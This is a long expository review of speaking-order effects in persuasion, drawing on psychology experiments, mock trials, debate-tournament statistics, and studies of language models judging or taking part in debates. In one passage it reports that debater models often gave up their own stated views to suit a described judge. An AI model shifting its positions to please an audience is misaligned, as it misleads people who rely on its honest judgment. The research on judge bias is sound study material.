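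Both examples assume step-by-step judging, in which people revise their opinion after each item. In end-of-sequence judging, they combine all the evidence and adjust once, so the items of +0.6 and −0.6 would cancel in either order. Primacy can still arise if people treat the first item as their starting point and adjust too little for the rest. Qiao and Lagnado write in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that Hogarth and Einhorn predicted primacy for end-of-sequence judgments in short, simple tasks but recency in complex ones, because people who can't hold everything in mind start updating as they go.

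In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested a situation closer to debate. Two speakers showed participants evidence about a set of five sticks, one trying to make the sticks seem long and the other trying to make them seem short. Participants gave more weight to the evidence they saw second.

A last word can also backfire if it is weak. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant of the belief-adjustment model, developed by McKenzie and colleagues (2002), in which the reference point is the minimum strength people expect of an argument. If they expect 0.3, an argument of strength 0.1 counts as −0.2 and lowers belief in the claim it supports. A debater with only weak arguments left might therefore do better not to use them.

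### Attention and involvement

Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, proposed that how hard people think determines whether the first message has more influence (primacy) or the last one does (recency). In their account, people who think carefully about the first message form a firm opinion that resists the second, while people who pay little attention form no such opinion and rely on the message they heard last. They tested this in two experiments that varied the order of opposing messages and the topic's personal relevance. As predicted, they found more primacy when the topic was personally relevant and more recency when it was not.

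*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) describes a study by Kassin and colleagues (1990) that found a similar difference between personalities. Participants saw an ambiguous piece of evidence, which the prosecution or the defence explained either beforehand or afterwards. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, were more influenced by explanations that came before the evidence, while the others were more influenced by explanations that came after it.

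Richard Petty and colleagues (2001) found that effort favoured the first side when the two sides formed clearly separate blocks, but favoured the second side when there was no clear division. An AI debate with several rounds lies between these formats, since the speeches are separate but the sides alternate. Findings from experiments with one long message per side may therefore not apply to it.

People also tend to discount evidence that conflicts with what they already think, and this confirmation bias could favor primacy. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* presents a mathematical model in which simulated people discount opinions far from their own, yet the most recent opinion still has more influence. The model leaves out the processes that supposedly switch people between recency and primacy, so it shows only that confirmation bias and recency are compatible.

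### Mock trials

Courts have a practical interest in whether speaking first or last is an advantage. In closing arguments at US criminal trials, the prosecution speaks first and also gets the final rebuttal, while German law gives the defendant the last word. Mock trials also resemble AI debates, because two advocates with fixed positions address a judge who has to choose between them.

Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) varied which side presented its evidence first and whether each side's arguments went from weak to strong or the reverse. They found significant recency effects in three of the four conditions. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that such experiments did not adequately simulate courtroom procedure. When he varied the order of witnesses and testimony while keeping the structure of a criminal trial, he found a primacy effect.

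Two older experiments described by Engel and colleagues make order effects even harder to predict. Stone (1969) asked mock jurors for a tentative verdict after each side's case and found clear primacy, although step-by-step judging should have produced recency. Insko (1962) varied whether each side's statement dealt with the opponent's evidence. When only the second statement discussed and dismissed that evidence, jurors favoured the second. The first statement could gain the advantage if it was the one with the rebuttal, provided the jurors already knew that the facts were in dispute. Part of the apparent advantage of speaking last may therefore come from answering the other side.

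Engel and colleagues ran two experiments that varied only the order of evidence. Participants judged an employee accused of stealing from a company safe, and could not return to a piece of evidence after seeing it. In the first experiment, which had 221 participants, one group saw the incriminating evidence and then the exonerating evidence, while the other saw the two kinds alternate. The first group gave a lower probability of guilt. Its conviction rate was also lower, 32% against 40% according to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

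The second experiment, with 332 participants, added the opposite order. Among participants who gave no opinion until the end, 28% convicted when the exonerating evidence came last and 55% when the incriminating evidence did. In the judge model used earlier for position bias, this is a pull of about 0.57 towards the side presented last, slightly more than the example judge's 0.49. But order and whether participants gave a provisional verdict together explained only about 4% of the variation in their estimates of guilt.

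The other participants gave that provisional verdict halfway through. Of those who had seen only incriminating evidence by then, about 60% leaned towards guilty, but only about 33% eventually convicted. Of those who had seen only exonerating evidence, 12% leaned towards guilty and about 58% eventually convicted. Engel and colleagues had expected an early opinion to strengthen primacy, but it made no detectable difference to the recency effect. This is hard to reconcile with the finding in Hovland's volume that commitment protects the first side. However, the provisional verdicts were explicitly non-binding and anonymous, so participants had little reason to stick to them.

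Qiao and Lagnado compared step-by-step with end-of-sequence judging. Their 159 participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence in a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. One group read the evidence one piece at a time and answered questions after each piece. The other group read each side's evidence as a set and answered questions only after each set. The step-by-step group showed a strong recency effect in both verdicts and estimates of guilt. The other group showed no significant order effect.

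In a second experiment, 93 participants judged the first side piece by piece and the second side as a set. The order effect was no longer significant, but the estimates still differed by about 5 percentage points toward recency. The margin of error was nearly 10 points, so a moderate effect remains possible.

The table compares the average estimated probability of guilt in the two orders. Its last row comes from the experiment in which McKenzie and colleagues paired a strong prosecution with a weak defence. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment.

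| Experiment | Defence last | Prosecution last | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engel and colleagues, second experiment, no provisional verdict | 54% | 69% | 15 |
| Qiao and Lagnado, step by step | 48% | 67% | 19 |
| Qiao and Lagnado, second side as a set | 55% | 61% | 5 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 72% | 75% | 3 |

The participants in the first row judged only once, at the end, yet they showed recency, while Qiao and Lagnado's end-of-sequence group did not. The difference may come from how the evidence was presented. Engel and colleagues controlled the sequence item by item and prevented rereading, whereas Qiao and Lagnado's end-of-sequence group received all of one side's evidence together. Their step-by-step group both saw and judged the evidence in pieces, so we can't tell from comparing the two groups whether the seeing or the judging caused the recency.

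Qiao and Lagnado favour an explanation based on Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's "story model", in which jurors assemble the evidence into a coherent narrative and the order of the two sides matters little once they have all the parts. Qiao and Lagnado also found that the step-by-step group's estimates roughly followed Bayes' rule, given how likely participants thought each piece of evidence was if the defendant was guilty or innocent. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the same evidence doesn't affect the final estimate. If participants were following the rule, the order must have changed how strong the evidence seemed to them, although small departures from the rule could also have added up over eight judgments.

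The strength of the final item also matters. In *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts*, mock jurors read a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence and convicted more often when a strong piece came last. The belief-adjustment model predicts no order effect if jurors treated even the weak pieces as evidence of guilt. The result makes more sense if they expected better evidence and counted the weak pieces in the defendant's favour, as in McKenzie and colleagues' variant of the model.

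Legal training offers no obvious protection against order effects. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of real cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and lay people, and found order effects in every group, with no sign that any group was less susceptible. They also found an "evaluation bias", in which people judged a piece of evidence more extremely if they had previously evaluated an opposing piece than if they had only read the opposing piece.

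### What a debate judge should be expected to do

The theories disagree about a judge who reads a short written debate and decides at once. Miller and Campbell's experiment implies little order effect, because there is no delay between the sides or before the verdict. Haugtvedt and Wegener's account implies primacy if the judge thinks hard and recency if the judge skims. The belief-adjustment model implies recency if the judge revises an opinion after every speech. If the judge waits until the end, the model implies primacy in a simple debate and recency in a complex one. A debate about a long story that the judge can't read probably counts as complex.

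The mock trials suggest that the way a judge receives the debate matters more than its length. A judge who sees one speech at a time and reports a probability after each is much like Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step group, so a recency effect is the best guess. A judge who gets the whole transcript and gives one verdict should show a smaller effect. Irving and colleagues' proposal to ask for the judge's opinion at several points could therefore create some of the instability it is meant to detect. An experimenter could check this by asking half of the judges for their opinion only at the end.

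A judge who can reread the speeches doesn't have to rely on memory, can compare a claim directly with its rebuttal, and chooses which speech to read last. Engel and colleagues ruled out rereading because they wanted to study order. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe a case in which format also seems to have mattered. Bergus and colleagues had found a recency effect in family physicians' diagnoses, but Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) found no order effect when they presented the task in a layout meant to suit the way people read. Heard and colleagues also noted that the physicians, unlike their own participants, had given an initial judgment, which may have served as an anchor.

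Judges who can reread may still be biased. In both of Engel and colleagues' experiments, participants came to rate the evidence for their chosen verdict as stronger, and the evidence against it as weaker, than they had before they knew about the case. The shift averaged 4% to 5% of the rating scale. A judge who has settled on an answer may reread mainly to confirm it, and one who starts again from the top reads the first speaker's speech again. Randomly allowing only some judges to scroll back, and recording which speeches they reopen, would show whether rereading weakens the order effect or only changes its direction.

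## Speaking order in competitive debating

Speeches in competitive debating respond to earlier speeches, unlike the prewritten cases in most mock trials. Large tournaments also hold dozens of debates at once on the same motion, the statement that one side supports and the other opposes. The results can show how often teams win from each place in the speaking order, but not how accurate the judges are, because most motions have no known right answer.

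### Who speaks first and last

British Parliamentary debating, the format of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), puts four teams of two in each room. Opening Government and Opening Opposition alternate for the first four speeches, then Closing Government and Closing Opposition alternate for the last four (Puthucheary and Gyula, 2025, *Debating at Oxford Schools*). All four teams compete with one another, even those on the same side, and the judges rank them from first to fourth. Teams do not choose their positions. *Draw Generation (BP)*, from the manual for the tournament software Tabbycat, describes an algorithm that balances the positions each team receives.

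In American policy debate (two against two) and Lincoln–Douglas debate (one against one), the affirmative side speaks both first and last. In return, the negative gets a long block of speaking time in the middle. In high-school Lincoln–Douglas, the affirmative has four minutes to answer a seven-minute speech. In high-school policy debate, the negative gives two speeches in a row, totalling thirteen minutes, and the affirmative has five minutes to answer them. In Canadian Parliamentary debate, the government similarly speaks last, but its closing rebuttal is three minutes long and comes straight after a ten-minute opposition speech.

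In Public Forum, another American format, the winner of a coin toss chooses either a side or a place in the speaking order, and the loser makes the other choice (National Speech & Debate Association, *Competition Events Guide*, 2017). The teams then alternate, so the second team gets one more chance to reply, as in a sequential AI debate.

| Format | Speaks first | Speaks last | What decides a team's place |
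|---|---|---|---|
| British Parliamentary | Opening Government | Closing Opposition | the tournament draw |
| Canadian Parliamentary | government | government | the tournament draw |
| Policy and Lincoln–Douglas | affirmative | affirmative | usually the draw, with exceptions in knockout rounds |
| Public Forum | either side | the other side | a coin toss and the teams' choices |

One such exception applies when two teams have already met. In the final described in the National Debate Tournament's *NDT Alumni News for 2025* (2025), Binghamton had to argue the negative because it had argued the affirmative against the same Kansas team in an earlier round.

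### What judges reward

Puthucheary and Gyula tell judges to disregard specialist knowledge and to credit a closing team only for what it adds. The judge asks, "what new contribution did that Closing team make?" A closing team that mostly repeats its opening team ranks below it, even if the repeated points are strong. Puthucheary and Gyula still think the format is roughly fair, because opening teams can use any argument but have only 15 minutes to prepare, while closing teams have longer to think and hear the other side first.

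Other judges have more freedom. *Choosing a Winner* (2025), a guide for Lincoln–Douglas judges from the US league NCFCA, suggests factors such as reasoning and focus on the motion but asks judges simply to decide who persuaded them more. A judge swayed by the last speech because it came last would still be following these instructions.

Most formats limit the advantage of speaking last by forbidding new arguments at the end. In British Parliamentary debating, the final opposition speaker may not introduce any, since nobody could answer them. Public Forum has a similar rule for its closing speech, the "final focus". According to a coaching article by Caspar Arbeeny, debaters often complain that the second team breaks this rule, and the first team has no remedy if the judge fails to notice. Even if the second team obeys the rule, it can answer everything in the other side's final focus and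 then explain, unopposed, why its own remaining argument matters most.

A related dispute concerns the second team's rebuttal, which comes earlier in the debate. *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* argues that the second team should have to answer both the opposing case and the opposing rebuttal in that speech, because otherwise it can defer part of its work and winning depends too much on the coin toss.

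### A Canadian tournament

The most detailed statistical study of position in a single tournament is by Paul-Erik Veel (2009), in the *Monash Debating Review*. He analysed 188 debates from a university tournament at McGill in January 2006. Government teams won only 82 of them (43.6%), even though they proposed the topic, spoke first and had the last word. If both sides were equally likely to win, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time.

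Veel then estimated how several factors affected a team's chance of winning. He measured each team's strength by its scores in other rounds. He also recorded whether the team came from one of four universities with a strong reputation, and whether either side had used an optional change to its speaking times. With these factors in the model, the government had no statistically significant disadvantage, and Veel concluded that there was no evidence of a systematic bias towards the opposition.

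Differences in team strength do not explain the gap, however. When Veel controlled for strength alone, the government still had about a 44% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. The disadvantage disappeared only when he accounted for whether the government had used an option to move one minute from its opening speech to its closing rebuttal, as about two-thirds of government teams did. In a model with strength, reputation and this option, a government team would win about 56% of debates against an equal opponent if it kept the standard times, and about 38% if it used the option. The average across all government teams is still 44%, so the average government team remains at a disadvantage, even though the model attributes that disadvantage to the option.

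Supporters of the option had expected a longer last word to help. The option was instead associated with worse results, but it may not have caused them. Teams with weak cases might choose a shorter opening speech because they have little to say. Veel raises this objection himself, and replies that many teams seem to use the option either always or never. His estimates are also imprecise. A simpler linear version of the full model gives a government team with standard times a 52% chance of winning in the first round, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

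### The world championships

The 2023 world championships provide a larger sample, with 64 debates on each of nine motions before the knockout stage. WUDC 2023's *Motion Statistics* gives the average points each position earned on each motion. First place earns three points, second two, third one and fourth none, so a team's points equal the number of opponents it beat. The averages below cover all 576 debates.

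| Position | Average points | Share of opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Opening Government | 1.48 | 49% |
| Opening Opposition | 1.75 | 58% |
| Closing Government | 1.32 | 44% |
| Closing Opposition | 1.45 | 48% |

If position made no difference, each average would be 1.5, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.09. Opening Opposition did clearly better than that and Closing Government clearly worse. Closing Opposition, which spoke last in every debate, was slightly below 1.5, but within the margin of error.

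An opposition team ranked above a government team in 55% of comparisons, and an opening team ranked above a closing team in 56%. Both rates follow from these figures. For example, the two opposition teams in a room averaged 3.2 points together. One of those points comes from the comparison between them, because one always beats the other. The remaining 2.2 come from the four comparisons with government teams, and 2.2 divided by 4 is 55%.

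The opposition's lead depended heavily on the motion. Opposition teams won 71% of these comparisons when the motion was that Taiwan should pursue friendlier ties with China, but 43% on a motion about whether art is subjective. If the nine motions are a sample of those the organisers might have set, the 95% margin of error around 55% is about 7 points, so the lead could reflect this particular set of motions. The opening teams' lead was steadier, with a margin of error of about 3 points, and they came out ahead on eight of the nine motions.

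The first two rounds of three smaller tournaments fit this pattern. Opening teams led in five of these six rounds, while government and opposition led in three each, according to the *Motion Statistics* for Yale IV 2022, NAUDC 2024 and VBC 2026.

### Two-sided debates elsewhere

WSDC 2025's *Motion Statistics* report results from the World Schools Debating Championships, a contest between national school teams in which the proposition speaks first and last. In the first four rounds, the proposition won 61 of 114 debates, or 54%, which is well within the range expected by chance. It won 10 of 28 debates on the first motion and 19 of 29 on the third.

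In Intelligence Squared's public debates, experts argue in front of an audience that votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) reports that the side supporting the motion won 60 of 118 debates, almost exactly half.

The imbalance is larger on debate.org, a website where users debated in writing and other users voted. *Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis* (2024) reports that Con, the side against the motion, won 65% of debates, excluding those with close results or few voters. The number of Con wins implies a sample of about 2,000 debates. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar 63% for three-round debates and suggests that Con benefits from often speaking last. But users could choose their topics, sides and opponents, so Con's win rate alone is weak evidence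 for that explanation.

There is little evidence on speaking order from US tournaments. Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer looked for side bias in twelve years of college Lincoln–Douglas results, and inventshah's *LD Debate Side Bias Analysis* provides a program that tests high-school results topic by topic. But the affirmative always speaks first and last in Lincoln–Douglas, so win rates by side can't isolate the effect of order. Public Forum results could separate side from order, but published win rates by speaking order are hard to find. The common view that speaking second is better rests mostly on coaches' experience.

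### Four explanations for an imbalance

Suppose the side speaking last wins 220 of 400 debates. If each side were equally likely to win, the standard error would be √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10 wins, so 220 is two standard errors above the expected 200. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that something favours the last side, but it does not show that the judges are biased. The motions may favour that side, speaking last may give it more chances to reply, stronger teams may have chosen to speak last, or the judges may favour whoever speaks last.

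To test whether the motion explains an imbalance between sides, a tournament can compare results on the same motion across many rooms, then see whether the imbalance persists on other motions. Suppose the invented 400 debates cover two motions equally. If the last side wins 130 of 200 on one and 90 of 200 on the other, the motions clearly matter. If it wins 110 on each, one unusual motion can't be responsible, but the organisers may still tend to choose motions that favour that side.

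British Parliamentary debating allows a closer comparison, because two teams in each room argue the same side of the same motion. In the WUDC 2023 results, Opening Opposition averaged 0.30 points more than Closing Opposition and did better on eight of the nine motions. Motions that favour the opposition cannot explain this gap, since they would help both teams. But the comparison does not isolate speaking order, because Opening Opposition also has first pick of the arguments and does not have to add anything to an earlier team's case.

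Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* describe a standard test of whether a motion was balanced. The program compares the wins on each side with an even split, then grades the imbalance by how unlikely it would be if the motion were fair. The mildest grades are weak evidence of imbalance. The 10–18 result from the schools championship is labelled "imbalanced at 50% level", though a fair motion would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time. Small tournaments can detect only large imbalances, since in 28 debates one side needs at least 20 wins, or 71%, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

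Some tournaments offer several motions and let each team veto the one it likes least. Tabbycat applies the same test to these vetoes, which reflect teams' views of a motion before the debate. An advantage from speaking order should affect all the motions about equally, so it should have little effect on which one a team vetoes. Malaysia UADC 2023's *Motion Statistics* records 8 government wins and 14 losses on a motion about history teaching, which government teams vetoed 24 times and opposition teams 8 times. Both the results and the vetoes suggest that the motion favoured the opposition. On a motion about Asian students at Western universities, the government won only 5 of 18 debates, but the vetoes were almost even at 22 to 20. Either the teams had misjudged the motion, or something other than the motion, possibly chance, favoured the opposition.

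Vetoes and results can also differ on which side a motion favours. In Australs 2018's *Motion Statistics*, negative teams vetoed a motion on banning trash talk 24 times and affirmative teams 10 times, yet the negative won 8 of the 13 debates on it. Teams that had vetoed the motion did not have to debate it, so those 13 debates are not a random sample.

One speaking position may win more often because stronger teams choose it. Random allocation rules out this explanation, and a draw that balances positions nearly does. In Public Forum, the coin toss is random, but teams then choose their side or speaking order. If stronger teams care more about speaking second and weaker teams care more about their side, second speakers will win more often even if order has no effect. Comparing all toss winners with all toss losers avoids this problem, but it measures the combined value of choosing a side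 or an order. To isolate the effect of order, organisers would have to assign both at random.

A speaking position's advantage could come from having more chances to reply or from judges who favour the position. As in sequential AI debates, random allocation can't separate these explanations, because the extra information comes with the position. A tournament could instead change the format, for example by assigning Veel's extra minute of rebuttal at random, and see whether results change. That would show whether reply time matters, but a judge who gives too much weight to the last speech might also respond to the extra minute.

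Comparing judges provides more direct evidence. Emma Pierson (2013) studied gender differences in more than 35,000 speaker scores and found that men averaged 1.2 points more per round than women (*Monash Debating Review*). She noted that this gap alone does not show that judges are sexist, because the speeches may have differed. She then looked at 17 judges who scored at both the European and the world championships in 2013. Those who favoured men more at one championship tended to do so at the other, which suggests that the judges' own preferences contributed to the scores. The same method would work for speaking order. If the judges who rank closing teams unusually high at one tournament also do so at the next, part of the effect comes from the judges.

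Kate Falkenstien compared panels and found that teams in early knockout rounds were more likely to advance if a judge from their home region was on the panel. This is stronger evidence of bias if organisers assign judges without regard to the teams' strength.

Both methods depend on differences between judges, so they would miss a preference for the last speaker that every judge shared. Detecting it would require a swap test, which presents the same speeches in both orders. A whole debate cannot be reordered because rebuttals respond to earlier speeches, but two closing speeches could be if they were written in advance, made no new arguments and did not reply to each other.

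## Speaking first or last before a model judge

Researchers can give a model judge the same debate transcript many times and change one detail of the prompt each time, whereas a tournament can put a debate before its judges only once. Model judges of finished debates have mostly favoured the side that spoke last, whether the debaters were people or other models. When a group of models settles a question among themselves, the model that speaks first has had more influence.

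### Human debates before GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Xinyi Liu, Pinxin Liu and Hangfeng He asked the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which side had won written debates from debate.org. The debates had three to five rounds and averaged about 1,600 words. The site's users had voted on which side argued more convincingly, and the researchers kept only debates with a margin of more than two votes.

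Last speakers won this vote more often than first speakers, so a judge that simply agreed with the voters would appear to favour the last speaker. Liu and colleagues therefore built a balanced set of 1,300 debates. Pro, the side supporting the motion, spoke last in half of them, and Con spoke last in the other half. Within each half, the voters had picked Pro and Con equally often.

The prompt contained the whole debate, with a label above each speech, and ended by asking for the winner's label. The labels were A and B, P and C, 1 and −1, or Pro and Con. Exchanging the labels or changing which one the closing question named first shifted the verdicts, even though the speeches stayed the same. With the labels A and B, naming Con second in every prompt instead of at random moved 86 of GPT-3.5's verdicts from Pro to Con and 25 the other way. For GPT-4 the counts were 54 and 6. A random order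 already names Con second about half the time, so switching from always naming Con first to always naming it second would have roughly twice the effect, or about 9 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 7 for GPT-4.

Labels could matter far more. When the experimenters swapped the sides' labels, 1 and −1, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict to favour the side now labelled −1 in 556 debates and the side now labelled 1 in only 33.

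Liu and colleagues could not swap the speaking order of finished debates in this way, so they compared debates in which Pro spoke last with other debates in which Con did. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Judge and labels (Pro/Con) | Pro wins when Pro spoke last | Pro wins when Con spoke last | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, A/B | 61% | 33% | 27 |
| GPT-3.5, P/C | 62% | 29% | 34 |
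| GPT-3.5, 1/−1 | 37% | 11% | 26 |
| GPT-3.5, Pro/Con | 65% | 37% | 28 |
| GPT-4, A/B | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| GPT-4, P/C | 43% | 35% | 8 |
| GPT-4, 1/−1 | 44% | 37% | 7 |

Chi-square tests showed that each result would have a probability below 1% if speaking order and verdict were unrelated. The effect also appeared despite GPT-3.5's strong bias toward the label −1, which gave Con most of the verdicts regardless of who spoke last.

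With the labels A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker as the winner in 64% of the balanced debates, and GPT-4 did so in 55%. In the simple judge model used earlier for position bias, these rates correspond to pulls of about 0.56 and 0.20 towards the last speaker. The mock jurors in Engel and colleagues' study showed a pull of 0.57, almost the same as GPT-3.5's.

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-4 on 52 Intelligence Squared debates, whose transcripts average more than 17,000 words. Pro won 11 of the 26 debates in which it spoke last and 7 of the 26 in which Con spoke last, a difference that chance would produce about a quarter of the time. The wording of the closing question had a much larger effect. With Con labelled B, GPT-4 picked Con in 94% of debates when the question named Con second and in 35% when it named Con first. Anyone who tests speaking order on long transcripts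 without also varying the closing question could easily mistake one effect for the other.

### Did last speakers also win with the voters?

They did. A rule that declares the last speaker the winner, without reading the debate, agreed with the voters in 67.5% of 6,058 debates. Con spoke last in about 78% of debates on the site, so the rule might have succeeded only because voters preferred Con. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Let x be Con's win rate when Con speaks last and y be Pro's win rate when Pro does, and suppose that Con won 60% of the debates overall. Then

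0.78x + 0.22y = 0.675

0.78x + 0.22(1 − y) = 0.60

and both x and y come to about 67%. If Con's overall share was 63% instead, Pro still won about 60% of the debates in which it spoke last.

The voters may have given too much weight to the last speech, or last speakers may have argued better because they had more to reply to. Self-selection could also have contributed. In a debate that Liu and colleagues reprint, the opening speaker thanks "whoever accepts this challenge". If users can read a challenge before accepting it, they can pick topics and opponents that look beatable, and the user who accepts usually speaks second.

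In an unbalanced sample of 1,500 debates, the voters usually picked the last speaker, so a model with the same tendency scores well on that sample whether or not the tendency is justified. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 86% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%, while two of the researchers agreed with them 77% and 79% of the time on a smaller sample. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from 2023, agreed with them 66% of the time, slightly less than always picking the last speaker would have.

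The balanced set removes this advantage, but it relies on votes, which are an imperfect measure of who argued better. Suppose that last speakers argued better in 75% of debates and that voters recognised the better side 85% of the time. Last speakers would then win 67.5% of the votes, which matches their actual share. They would have argued better in 94% of the debates they won and 35% of those they lost. A balanced set contains equal numbers of these wins and losses, so a judge who always recognised the better side would pick the last speaker in about 65% of its debates, close to GPT-3.5's 64%. If voters were right 95% of the time, the figure would be 54%, close to GPT-4's 55%.

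So a judge that favours the last speaker in the balanced set is not necessarily biased. Comparing the two judges gives better evidence of bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the same debates, so the quality of the speeches can't explain why GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker 9 points more often than GPT-4. Since GPT-4 also agreed with the voters more closely, at least part of GPT-3.5's preference for the last speaker was probably bias.

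### The second debater's advantage

Carro and colleagues tested speaking order in debates between models. They began with 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently.

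These models then debated one another in all six pairings, with three speeches of about 200 words per side. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was a weaker model that explained its reasoning before picking a stance. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment measures win rates but not judge accuracy.

In the sequential format, each pairing debated every question twice, with each model opening once. In five pairings, the second debater won far more of the 290 debates than the 128 to 162 (44% to 56%) expected from a fair coin. In the remaining pairing, o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second debater also won more than half, but by a smaller margin.

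That pairing was the most uneven: o3 won 76% of its debates against Gemini. When one debater usually wins, fewer debates are close enough for speaking order to decide. In the simple judge model, a pull of 0.4 towards the second speaker would give that speaker about 174 wins in 290 debates if the debaters were equal, but only about 166 if they were as unevenly matched as these two. The mismatch could therefore explain some of the exception.

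Carro and colleagues describe the overall result as a systematic judge bias in favour of the second debater. But the second debater also had an extra reply, which could have earned it more wins even from a perfectly fair judge. The debaters also differed in another way, unrelated to replying.

### Who chose the stance?

Before each sequential debate, the model that would speak first read a description of the judge and chose which stance to defend. Its opponent had to defend the other.

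The descriptions of the judge were false. Carro and colleagues wrote them to conflict with the debater's own view, for example by describing the judge as vindictive, to test whether models would abandon their views to please an audience. The models often did. But the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description and was instructed to be objective, so first debaters often chose a stance to suit a description that did not fit the judge.

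This could have cost them debates in two ways. The models won more often when they defended a stance they had held beforehand, and first debaters had frequently given theirs up. The judge also seems to have had opinions of its own, since it picked the same stance in about 86% of the sequential debates on a question. If first debaters chose the stance it liked less in 60% of debates, and speaking order had no effect at all, the second debater would win

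0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57%

of the time, or about 166 debates out of 290. That is enough to fall outside the range for a fair coin.

Carro and colleagues say that each model in a pairing took a turn speaking first and argued both stances, so stance assignment could not explain the result. But their procedure does not guarantee this. If both models chose the same stance for a question, the first speaker defended it in both debates. If they chose opposite stances, each model defended its own choice in both debates, and only the speaking order changed.

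The questions with opposite choices therefore offer a much cleaner test, since the same model defends the same stance once speaking first and once speaking second. Counting the second debater's wins on those questions alone would remove the effects of stance and debating skill. If the second debater still won more often, the speaking order would have to be the cause, although the count would not separate the effect of better replies from any preference for the last word.

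The range for a fair coin also assumes 290 independent debates. When both models choose the same stance, a judge who dislikes it will tend to favour the second debater twice, so the two results provide less evidence than two independent ones. If the same speaking position won both debates in every pair, the 95% range would widen to about 121 to 169. The five pairings are not independent confirmations either, because they all used the same questions and the same judge.

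### Simultaneous debates as a comparison

Carro and colleagues also ran simultaneous debates, in which neither side has an extra reply. Both models argued both stances, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read every transcript in both display orders. The researchers averaged the two orders to rank the debaters, but the same verdicts could also show whether the judge favours the speech printed second when neither debater had more information. If it does, that preference probably explains part of the second debater's advantage in sequential debates. If it doesn't, the extra reply and the choice of stance become more likely explanations.

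The format did affect which models looked persuasive. Carro and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and uses the gap between two players' ratings to give their expected win rate. In sequential debates Gemini 2.0 Flash was practically level with GPT-4o, leading by 6 points. In simultaneous debates GPT-4o led by 53 points, enough to win about 58% of their debates. The ratings of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Some models may be better than others at using an extra reply, but the stance assignments also differed between the formats, so the turns alone may not have caused the change.

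Judge accuracy is a less sensitive way to compare the formats. Kenton and colleagues used both sequential and simultaneous debates on questions with known answers, so one can check whether judges are wrong more often when one side has an extra reply. But if the correct side speaks second half the time, an advantage for the second speaker hardly changes average accuracy, as with answer position. To detect it, an experimenter has to report accuracy separately for debates where the correct side spoke first and debates where it spoke second.

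### Reversing the order in Debate-to-Detect

Han, Zheng and Tang (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Debate-to-Detect*. Their system uses GPT-4o to decide whether a news item is real or fake. One team of four agents argues that the item is real and another argues that it is fake, in openings, rebuttals, free debate and closing statements. One judge agent then writes a neutral summary. Five others score the debate on factuality, reliability of sources, reasoning, clarity and ethics, each dividing seven points between the two sides, for a total of 35.

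The team arguing that the item is real normally speaks first. When Han and colleagues reversed the order for 100 real and 100 fake items, 12 of the 200 verdicts changed. When they kept the order but renamed the teams from "Affirmative" and "Negative" to "Supporter" and "Skeptic", 9 changed. Wherever a verdict changed, the scores were within five points of the originals.

Han and colleagues concluded that the system is robust to speaking order, and their results put a fairly tight limit on any effect. Even if all 12 changed verdicts had favoured the side that now spoke last, that side's share would have risen by only 6 points. In the debate.org experiment with the labels A and B, the comparable difference was 10 points for GPT-4 and 27 for GPT-3.5. With 200 items, though, the true rate of change could be as high as about 10%.

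Some of the 12 changes were probably due to chance, because reversing the order meant holding a new debate, and the debaters' settings allowed random variation in what they wrote. Han and colleagues did not report how many verdicts change when the system debates the same item again in the original order, or which side gained from the reversal. The result therefore puts an upper limit on the effect of speaking order but does not show its direction.

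The procedure may also explain why order mattered so little. Both sides make a closing statement after answering each other, and a summary gathers the arguments before any judge awards points. A judge that works from an organised summary should be less likely to favour whatever it read last. Han and colleagues found that the system did worse without its separate stages and scoring criteria, but they did not test whether these features reduced the effect of order.

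### Groups of models without an outside judge

Many researchers use "multi-agent debate" to mean a procedure in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Unlike in a contest before a judge, no model has to defend an assigned answer.

In September 2026, Xu, Hooi and Qiao studied such groups in *When Order Matters*. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds and decided by majority vote. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly in academic subjects such as science and mathematics. They compared groups in which the stronger model spoke first with groups in which it spoke last.

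The researchers measured influence by asking every model for its answer beforehand. If the stronger and weaker models disagreed and the group later settled on one of their two answers, they counted the model that had given that answer as the influential one.

| | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's influence | 79.8% | 58.8% |
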